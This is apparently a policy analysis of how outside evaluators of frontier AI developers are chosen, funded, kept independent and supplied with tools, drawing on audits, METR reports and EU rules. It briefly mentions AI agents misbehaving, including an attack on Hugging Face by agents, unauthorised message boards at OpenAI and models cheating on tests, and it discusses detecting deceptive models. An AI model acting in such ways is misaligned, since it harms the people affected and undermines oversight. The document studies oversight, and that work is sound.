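Auditors reported that 7% of the plants under the old rules exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing numbers that let the plants pass.

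Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly where the factory had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

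The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. An AI regulator that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

The findings apply most directly to compliance audits like those in Illinois, where the developer also hires the auditor. They apply less directly to METR, which accepts no fee and has a reputation to protect.

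Random assignment would also be harder in AI because few organisations can examine how a frontier developer monitors its agents, whereas any competent auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions. If only three teams are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, the evaluator can be drawn from only two.

Back-checks are harder for AI too. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later, but an AI model may have changed by then or, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack, may no longer be available. A back-check of an AI audit would need the developer to keep the old version and its records. Judgements are also hard to check, because two careful, honest teams can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough.

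Back-checks also require staff. In the high-demand case, compliance audits and assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs) take 1,500 person-weeks a year. Repeating a fifth of that work would take another 300 person-weeks, or about seven full-time people. Repeating only a few of the tests in each assessment would take less time and still give evaluators a reason to be careful.

### Goodwill and redactions

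Evaluators who take no fees still depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some judgement calls in the Hugging Face report were affected by their wish to stay on good terms with companies, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on parts of the report that it had no need to redact. In response, the investigators made corrections and edits for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Authors often accept such comments, and some of the changes probably made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell which passages OpenAI influenced.

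Evaluators have an incentive to please developers, much as credit rating agencies have an incentive to please the issuers that pay them, except that the reward is access instead of a fee. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's report can invite a different evaluator next time, or none. A legal right of access to the company would change this incentive, but more donations to evaluators would not.

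Companies exercise formal control over publication by redacting evaluators' reports. METR's statements about what companies removed from its reports are the best primary evidence of how they have used this power.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Companies | METR's account of the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Risk of rogue AI agents | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No other redactions important to the conclusions, except where noted |
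| 26 August | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No other redactions important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| 5 November | How far AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative was removed |
| 5 November | Anthropic's risk report, section on automated research | Anthropic | All redactions important to the conclusions are described |

Anthropic may have heavily redacted one of the November reports because of its subject, rather than because the company has become more secretive. The report covered how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which competitors would like to know, and Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended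 on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Even so, readers had to take a great deal on trust. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. An outside expert who saw the evidence might have reached a different conclusion. A report's value depends more on the evaluator's independence when the company removes more of the evidence.

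Anthropic's redaction rights in November were also broader than those it had described for embedded evaluators in September, because it could redact anything non-public. The French technology site Clubic emphasised that Anthropic can't veto the METR team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). That protects the conclusions, but Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence for them.

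### Friends and former colleagues

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw under the same standard.

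*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see AI as a grave danger.

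These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and they could bias an evaluator in either direction. An evaluator may go easy on a friend's employer, or be harder on a company they left unhappily. People in the field reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would catch only some of these cases. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should withdraw if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. That rule would not cover friendships, and it would not clearly cover a spouse's seat on a nonprofit board. Evaluators could disclose such ties in each report, which would take little time and make no one ineligible.

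Choosing evaluators from outside this community would replace social pressure with financial pressure. Booz Allen, a technology and defence contractor, already tests AI systems for clients. Its staff probably have fewer friends at frontier developers, but the firm depends on fees from its clients.

### Whether embedding leads to capture

Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding evaluators in AI companies will encourage capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the organisation it oversees. If evaluators work mainly inside these companies and on the companies' terms, people may come to see outside evaluation as a service for developers. Evaluators would then pay less attention to schools, workplaces and others affected by AI. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

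Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority that embedded evaluators lack, and even that may not prevent capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision of banks. Beim reported in 2009 that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks.

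Anthropic defends embedding evaluators in the company by arguing that outsiders otherwise miss too much. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. They can also watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. This could help them find blind spots and check whether the company is keeping its promises.

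METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that Anthropic has not completely captured it. In May 2026 METR wrote that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and framing of the questions, and said that it is generally hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

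In November METR partly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time after getting extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement matters because a company is supposed to notice that its models have crossed such a threshold before the danger becomes serious.

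Neither review settles whether moving into Anthropic affects METR's findings, because METR wrote the May review months before its team moved in, and the November review appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the move. Capture usually develops over years, as people get to know each other and start to share assumptions. METR has also not yet had to tell Anthropic that one of its models is too dangerous to keep, which would test the relationship much more.

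The objections to embedding evaluators in a company are mostly about who controls the arrangement. Several of them would not apply if the evaluator worked at the company but had a legal right to stay and was paid by someone else. The social pressure would remain. Rotating staff could reduce it, but each replacement would need training in how the company's systems work.

### Rules for platform audits in the EU

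The EU already requires independent audits of some AI products under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which covers very large platforms and search engines. Each service must pay for an audit at least once a year. The EU has designated 28 services, including ChatGPT, so there will be at least 28 audits a year once the newest duties apply. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

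The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions, and it must not obstruct or unduly influence the work. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not.

Article 37 restricts who may audit in four ways:

- The auditor can't have provided the company with other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
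- It can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise, technical competence and objectivity.

Article 37 limits the worst conflicts, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the incentive that damaged credit ratings remains. A ban on related services might also miss Accenture's main conflict with Anthropic, because much of Accenture's consulting business with Claude serves its own clients, not Anthropic.

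The 12-month rule could exclude many AI specialists. If a developer paid an evaluator to test its safeguards in March, the evaluator might be unable to audit them until the following year. Large accounting and consulting firms can assign their audit and advisory teams to different clients, but a ten-person laboratory may have to choose between auditing and advising.

An independent audit doesn't help much if it has the wrong scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of New York City's law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

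### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a fund that chooses evaluators for them. A law would require companies to pay in advance and allow legal action against those that don't. Fees would rise with the expected workload, and a public body would approve the fund's budget. The fund would keep separate accounts for assessments, for developing methods and training new evaluators, for publishing overall results and for administration, plus a reserve for incidents and repeat tests.

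Compulsory fees already help fund oversight in other fields. US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and public companies help fund the board that oversees their auditors. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust separates the board from Meta's management, but the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time.

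The fund's administrator would assign evaluators through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. Companies could give technical advice on the call for proposals but could not vote. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan. The committee would first judge their expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among bids that passed. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

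The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment. It could not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which would remove the temptation to be lenient or to exaggerate. Its administrator would not see the findings. Humane Intelligence, where Kalkar and Chowdhury work, could bid for this money, although the rules would prevent it from choosing its own clients.

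The cost would be small for the companies. The high estimate of demand was equivalent to 53 full-time people. At $500,000 each, they would cost $26.5 million a year, or an average of $2.65 million for each of ten developers. Even if computing and overheads tripled the bill, it would be about $80 million, a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend together each year.

Delay is a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act would require assessments every six months. If a tender took eight weeks and agreeing on access took nine, as OpenAI's latest agreements did, nine of the 26 weeks would be left for the assessment, one fewer than the high estimate allowed. The fund could begin the next tender before the current assessment ended, or appoint an evaluator for several rounds. Longer appointments would save time but give evaluators and staff more time to become friends.

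Politics may be an even greater obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never created the board.

### Reviews ordered by a regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". The firm pays, and either the firm or the authority appoints the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar powers for AI, although lawmakers would have to define what justifies a review. If the developer could appoint the reviewer, it could again look for a lenient one, so an AI regulator would do better to choose the reviewer itself.

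Such reviews would use scarce evaluators only where a regulator saw a reason for concern. They would miss problems the regulator had not noticed, so they would work better alongside regular assessments than in place of them.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Cost in speed | Effect on the number of eligible evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 rules | The company | Small, because companies can book auditors in advance | Excludes firms that recently did related work for the company |
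| Compulsory pooled fund | An independent committee | Weeks for bidding, and for access each time the evaluator changes | Excludes firms with conflicts, but grants could help new ones start |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the company | Work starts only after the regulator finds a reason and sets the scope | Excludes few in law, but the reviewer must be free at short notice |

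### What strict independence costs

The effect of any independence rule depends on how many people it excludes and which assessments it excludes them from. Even if supply outside government matches the high estimate, equivalent to 68 full-time people, barring more than 22% of them from all assessments would leave too few to meet the high estimate of demand.

Barring people only from assessing companies they have ties to would reduce the supply of evaluators much less than barring them from all assessments. A former Anthropic employee could still examine Google, and someone whose spouse works at OpenAI could examine Meta. If each person had a conflict with only one of ten developers, careful scheduling could keep almost everyone at work. Conflicts among specialists could still leave gaps. If the only two available biologists had both worked for the same developer, nobody could assess its biological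 risks until one became eligible or someone else was trained.

Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies in the United States and China review each other's models. Because these companies employ many of the people with the right skills, this would greatly enlarge the pool of evaluators. But a company that redacts evidence to keep it from competitors is unlikely to let them review its models.

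## Ways to get more scrutiny from scarce experts

Independence rules reduce the number of eligible evaluators. Training can add new ones, and shared tools, standard contracts and automation can help each evaluator finish more assessments. Most of these methods take up experts' time before they save any.

### Training and certification

New evaluators learn largely from people who are already short of time. Suppose each trainee learns on the job for six months and takes up a quarter of an experienced evaluator's time. Ten trainees would use 65 person-weeks, or 18% of the time evaluators outside government can work in a year, at the low estimate of eight full-time people. Once trained, the ten would replace that time in six and a half weeks. If developers hired nine of them, the one who stayed would need almost a year and a half. Training is worthwhile unless developers hire nearly all the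 trainees.

Universities are probably the quickest source of trainees. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have much of the technical skill needed. People without accreditation could learn by doing limited technical work in a team led by an accredited auditor. Students would also need conflict-of-interest rules, because some will hope to work for the companies they examine.

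It is hard to tell who is qualified to evaluate AI. Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says the field should build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Established firms like Brown's might also benefit if accreditation kept out competitors, but clients do have this problem. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, adds that existing credentials "often prove very little".

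Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. Kalkar and colleagues would test evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, with some of the test cases hidden among ordinary work. For example, an examiner might plant falsified entries in a set of AI transcripts and see whether the evaluator notices. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a privacy certificate that holders must renew every two years as one model for keeping skills current. That schedule may be too slow for frontier AI, where even METR's expanded set of tasks soon became almost too easy for the best models.

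A certificate can also reward the wrong skills. If the exam consists of a list of checks, courses will teach the list, and auditors may complete every item without noticing a danger that isn't on it. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a lucrative market will encourage this kind of evaluation. They also note that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still reach a wrong conclusion if the method doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

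Their remedy is to keep checking evaluators' work. An oversight body would inspect a random selection of finished evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. Evaluators with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments until the body had reviewed their status. These inspections are harder to game than an exam, but the inspectors would need much the same skills as the evaluators.

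Certification will probably arrive too late for the first legal deadlines. Congress passed the first US securities laws in 1933 and 1934, but did not create today's oversight board for auditors until 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. California has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate verification organisations, and Illinois's audit duty begins the same day. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what officials can already verify, such as an organisation's expertise and its procedures for checking its own work, and adding requirements as better methods appear.

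### Shared tools and standard terms

Some of the work is much the same in every assessment. Evaluators need computers to run the tests, isolated environments where an AI agent can't do damage, and storage for the results. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes a platform that provides all three. An evaluator lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination and stores the results in a searchable database. It can also scan old transcripts for signs of cheating. METR released Hawk as open-source software in the spring of 2026 for others to use, including at least one government unit.

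Hawk runs tests written in Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR has an older tool of its own but now recommends Inspect for new projects, according to METR's *Vivaria*. When two evaluators use the same framework, one can rerun the other's test without rewriting it.

The time a shared tool saves depends on how often an evaluator uses it. Suppose an assessment takes 10 person-weeks to set up and 20 to carry out. A team of six has 270 person-weeks a year, enough for nine assessments. If a shared tool halves the set-up time but takes 20 person-weeks a year to install and maintain, the team can finish ten assessments. An evaluator that does only two assessments a year would spend 20 person-weeks to save 10.

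Small evaluators might therefore be better off using someone else's installation, although the host could then cut them off. For joint government tests, Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get models and computing power directly, not only through the lead institute's platform, under written terms that last several years. If evaluators share Hawk, a fault in it could affect all their results in the same way. Hawk also runs on the cloud service of Amazon, which develops AI models itself.

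Standard terms can shorten negotiations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, conflicts of interest, control over methods, disclosure of results and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, applies it by asking for versions of a model without safety filters and refusing any payment that depends on the findings. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information from a report but can't have a result removed for being unfavourable.

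OpenAI took just over nine weeks to go from promising deeper access to signing its latest agreements. If a developer accepted AEF-1 as a starting point, the lawyers would only have to discuss the exceptions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate each assessment, so that evaluators don't lose time looking for the right person.

However, AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. If a developer refuses to provide an unfiltered model, SecureBio can report that its access was inadequate but can't compel the developer to provide one. A developer could also hire an evaluator with looser standards. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to publish whether each assessment meets AEF-1, which would at least make such choices visible.

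Evaluators can also avoid repeating the same tests. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a US government service that tests submitted models on data kept out of their training. Developers don't have to organise an evaluation themselves, and the public can compare the results. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifications for AI* reports that the Appia Foundation, a new industry body, is writing specifications that would let a company reuse evidence its AI supplier has gathered.

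Reused evidence about a model can't settle whether a particular use of the model is safe. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that she has to help clients define a good result "a hundred percent of the time."

Evaluators can't share everything either, because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that outsiders may have seen, it has probably learned the answers. Private tests are more trustworthy, but each evaluator has to write its own.

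### Assessing a company at intervals

Most outside evaluators test models shortly before release, so developers' release schedules determine when evaluators are busy. For risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, METR considers it much more promising to assess a whole company at intervals, as it did for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Assessing a company periodically instead of testing each model won't necessarily save staff time. If a company released eight models a year and each test took 10 person-weeks, the tests would take 80 person-weeks. Two company assessments of 40 person-weeks each would also take 80. But they would let evaluators spread the work over the year and examine shared safeguards once instead of with every model.

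It also can't replace every test of a new model. An assessment in March can't show whether a model released in June will help someone make a biological weapon. For dangers that arise when the public gets access, evaluators still need to test the model before its release.

The main weakness of periodic assessments is that incidents can happen between them. METR's first assessment window closed on 16 March 2026, and the unauthorised message boards at OpenAI (from May) and the Hugging Face attack (in July) both came before its next planned round.

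If visits last four weeks and begin every 26 weeks, the chance that a problem overlaps with one is

(4 + number of weeks the problem lasts) / 26

If a problem is equally likely to begin at any time, one that lasts two weeks has a 23% chance of overlapping with a visit, and one that lasts ten weeks has a 54% chance. Only problems that last at least 22 weeks are certain to overlap with a visit, and evaluators could still miss them. Evaluators can look for earlier problems in the company's records, but by then the company may have deleted the records or retired the model.

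Companies can also prepare for an assessment if they know it is coming. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option, though evaluators would need to have access arranged beforehand.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes METR calling for a "sufficiently frequent" practice of outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency by how fast the thing being assessed changes. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a major training run, release or incident. Automated systems would monitor the product's behavior for day-to-day changes. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts it relied on changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be, and if every small update counted, evaluators would spend most of their time renewing old conclusions.

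Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment. They accept periodic visits, with extra ones after serious events, only as a temporary measure. The few available evaluators can either watch one or two companies closely or visit more of them occasionally. Periodic visits seem the better use of their time, provided companies have to preserve their records and report serious incidents between visits.

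### Public and private auditors

Governments could save time by leaving some of the work to private auditors. Stein and colleagues studied nine industries and found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the possible harm is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, and companies' claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, for example, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise the auditors.

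Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could review a company's governance and security and test models by sending them questions. Many cybersecurity and accounting firms already do similar work, so they could take this on, which would free specialists in frontier AI for the tests only they can do.

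Brundage and colleagues also want public oversight, but would have private auditors do most of the work, including audits that need confidential access. They think governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and they don't want to concentrate control over AI in one institution. They do expect governments to be involved at the highest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors might need security clearances.

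The case studies can't settle this disagreement because Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in each industry but not how well the audits work. Officials may inspect aircraft because they do it better than private firms, or because governments took on the job after a series of crashes. Stein and colleagues also estimated that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public audit staff, which would be hard to achieve while governments have trouble hiring. Private auditors could start sooner, but they would have the conflicts of interest that public inspectors are supposed to avoid.

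Dividing the work among specialists can also leave dangers unnoticed when they arise from a combination of findings. A security firm might report a weak password system, and a model evaluator might find that an AI agent is good at guessing passwords, without either realizing that the agent could break into the system. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for the whole assessment, including subcontractors' work.

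Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates also give a rough idea of how much labour this would require. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level of assurance and $1 million or more at the second, though these figures are very uncertain. If all the money paid for staff at $500,000 a year, a first-level audit would take 27 to 54 person-weeks and a second-level audit at least 90. This is broadly in line with the earlier high-demand assumptions of 30 person-weeks for a compliance audit and 120 for an assessment by a verification organisation. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, in the near term, for the companies closest to the leading edge.

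### How an automated judge works

AI can already run thousands of tests overnight, but someone has to decide whether each answer is good. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how to train an AI judge to assess answers as an expert would. They work for Forum AI, which ran one of the chatbot tests before the US midterms, so they were evaluating their own organisation's method.

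1. Senior practitioners examine AI answers and explain how they would judge them. Forum AI spent several hundred hours on such interviews across several fields.
2. A small group turns the explanations into written standards, with rating scales and examples.
3. Other experts apply the standards to a set of answers without seeing one another's ratings, and a senior expert settles disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the AI judge until its ratings match the experts' as closely as possible. A person reviews the judge's steps after every change.
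5. The team tests the judge on answers it did not use for these adjustments.

The standards stay fixed during the fourth step, so engineers can't improve the judge's score by redefining a good answer. Ordinary code does the parts that need no judgement, such as adding up scores, so the AI has fewer chances to make mistakes.

Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI answers about the news. In both columns of the table, 1 is a perfect score. The experts' score is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The judge's score combines how many of its labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

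| Task | Agreement between two experts | Judge's match with the experts' final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Spot state-controlled sources | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Decide whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Identify its political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for narrow tasks. Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 for the judge Codex built and 0.03 for the one Claude Code built, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agents had no expert-labelled examples and only one chance to revise their work, so the comparison can't show which part of the experts' help mattered most.

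The judge did much worse when rating the overall quality of a whole answer's sources. Its ranking of answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of 12.8 points out of 100. It was also less reliable on some of the rarer types of source, and its score falls from 0.81 to 0.75 when all six types count equally. Unreliability on rare cases would be a serious weakness in safety work, where those cases are often the ones that matter.

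On political lean, the experts' agreement with one another fell just short of the 0.67 minimum that Forum AI had set. A judge can't reliably reproduce a standard that experts apply inconsistently. Forum AI also hasn't finished validating its judge of factual accuracy, which has to find each claim in an answer and check it against outside evidence.

The method may not transfer easily to catastrophic risk. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is trustworthy when a field has regular patterns and experts get feedback on their judgements. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody has had much feedback on whether an AI model would cause a catastrophe, so an automated judge could copy experts' opinions faithfully and still be wrong. The method should work better for narrower questions, such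 as whether an agent deleted a log file without permission.

Each new field also needs its own experts, standards and labelled examples. In frontier safety, those experts are largely specialists who are already overworked. A judge would be worth their time only if evaluators used it often and the standards didn't soon go out of date.

### Why human checking becomes the slow stage

When AI reads the transcripts for an assessment, people still have to plan the assessment, check the findings and write the report. Suppose an assessment takes 100 person-days, 60 of them for reading transcripts. If AI did all the reading instantly, the other 40 person-days of work would remain. If people then spent 20 person-days checking the AI's work, the assessment would still take 60 person-days, a useful saving of 40%. If the AI produced more findings than a person would, checking them could use up that saving.

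For some purposes, a person needs to check only a sample of the answers. In the earlier example of seven chatbots and 7,000 answers about voting, checking every answer would take one person 350 hours. If an AI judge graded them all and a person checked a random tenth, the checking would take 35 hours. If the judge was wrong 15% of the time, the person would find about 105 of its mistakes. That would be enough to estimate the judge's error rate and correct the overall result, but about 945 mistakes would remain undetected. The evaluator would therefore still have to check an individual answer before using it to accuse a company of a particular failure.

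Rare events are much harder. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents. If an AI judge gave a false alarm on one transcript in a thousand, that scan would produce 481,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, one person would need more than 13 working years to check them all. With one false alarm in a million, checking them would take about 24 hours. Evaluators can use a second AI to sort the alarms, but they need to know how often it discards a real incident.

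Evaluators who want to save expert time may gain more from a judge with fewer false alarms than from a faster one. They can also have the judge quote the passage behind each finding, so that a person can check the finding without reading the whole transcript.

Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost of audits but warn that the savings may not last. As missed problems become more dangerous, auditors may need to run more tests and check more results.

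### When the tool comes from the company under review

An evaluator may have little choice but to use the developer's own model, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where the AI analysts were often unreliable. That model may be the most capable one available, or the only one allowed to read the company's confidential records.

The model may share blind spots with the one it is examining, because the same company trained both. It might also judge its own behaviour leniently. Forum AI used Anthropic's Claude Code for its expert-guided judge, so anyone using that judge to compare Claude with other chatbots would need to check whether it favours Claude.

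The company also controls the tool. It could change the model halfway through an assessment, limit the evaluator's usage, or read the evaluator's questions. The questions alone might reveal which problems the evaluator suspects. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without permission, but outsiders would find it hard to verify that a company was keeping this promise on its own computers.

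Using two models from different companies as judges would help, since they are less likely to share faults. But Goldfarb and colleagues warn that two models can agree with each other and both disagree with the experts. A better check is to give a judge cases that people have already labelled, including some where the company's model behaved badly, and count its errors. The company must not see these cases in advance, and someone has to keep writing new ones.

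An evaluator could avoid most of the company's control by running an openly available model on its own computers. Such models are some months behind the best ones and might miss more, but the independence could be worth it for a first pass through ordinary transcripts. To detect deception by the most capable models, though, the evaluator may need an equally capable judge and enough people to check its work.

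## Rules for when demand exceeds capacity

Even if more evaluators are trained and their tools improve, a developer will sometimes have a model ready when no qualified evaluator is free. A law that requires outside evaluation can then waive the requirement, delay the release, or allow a less thorough evaluation.

### Lapse, wait or a lighter check

A developer that can't find an outside evaluator may have done nothing wrong. Its own staff have usually tested the model, and customers lose a useful product if the company can't release it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". If that is right, occasionally releasing a model without an outside assessment does little harm.

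But a developer that can skip the evaluation if it can't find an evaluator has little reason to look hard for one. It could ask too late, offer terms that serious evaluators refuse, or hire the evaluators as its own staff. A company in a hurry might ask too late without meaning to. The rule would also discourage people from starting evaluation firms, because developers would not have to pay for more capacity when it ran short.

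If the product has to wait for evaluation, the developer wants more evaluators. In the earlier example, a team that is busy 80% of the time has an average wait of 16 weeks. A developer that expected a new model to bring in an extra $20 million a week would lose $320 million in that time, while six more evaluators would cost about $3 million a year. US drug companies accepted fees for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews in 1992 partly because the reviews were slow.

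Waiting can harm other people too. Users may be stuck with an older model that is less safe than the one in the queue. The rule also gives a reason to create a shortage to a rich developer, who could book every qualified team for a year and leave a smaller rival with none. Delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

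A lighter check lets outsiders examine at least part of the system on time. Cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues suggest that the labour needed for one audit at their second level of assurance could cover up to three at the lowest level. But the lighter audits would probably miss a problem that the company had overlooked or hidden.

Developers may also prefer the lighter check. A regulator could make it less attractive by limiting the release to fewer users until evaluators finish the full assessment, and by setting a deadline for that assessment. Because this only postpones the full assessment, a lighter check helps with a temporary shortage but not a permanent one.

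Waiting for an evaluator seems the better rule when a model could cause irreversible harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. For most other risks, a lighter check and a limited release would probably have fewer drawbacks. Letting the requirement lapse is the hardest rule to defend, because it rewards the developer for failing to find an evaluator.

### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

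The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with a chapter on the safety of the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff test these models, with two exceptions listed in Appendix 3.5.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create materially different risks, its scores on simple benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

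The other exception applies when a developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the search fails, the developer still has several duties:

1. It must run its own evaluations to the code's full standard.
2. When it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, it must take into account the "potential additional uncertainty" from having no outside evaluation.
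3. It can go ahead only if it still finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.
4. It must justify its use of the exception in a report to the EU's AI Office.
5. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

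The code lets the duty to use outside evaluators lapse before release, but the developer may still have to delay the release if the added uncertainty makes the risk unacceptable. The developer judges this itself, and the code doesn't specify how much extra margin to allow. A developer that wants to release its model could decide that the missing evaluation hardly matters, and the AI Office would have to show that the developer was wrong.

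The exception also covers evaluators who exist but are busy. A call that is open for 20 business days lasts four weeks. In the earlier queue model, with arrival rate λ, completion rate μ and utilisation ρ, the share of requests that wait longer than *t* weeks is

ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)t)

For a team with four-week jobs and 80% utilisation, this is 0.8 × e^(−0.05 × 4), or about 65%. About two times in three, the team could not start before the call closed, although it could have done the work later. Developers could avoid many of these failures by opening the call months before release. The code requires an "early" search but doesn't define "early".

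Strict independence rules could make developers' searches for an outside evaluator fail more often. Under the code, an outside evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. A small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify to test that developer's models. The rule is sensible, but each firm it excludes makes it easier for a developer to report that it found no evaluator.

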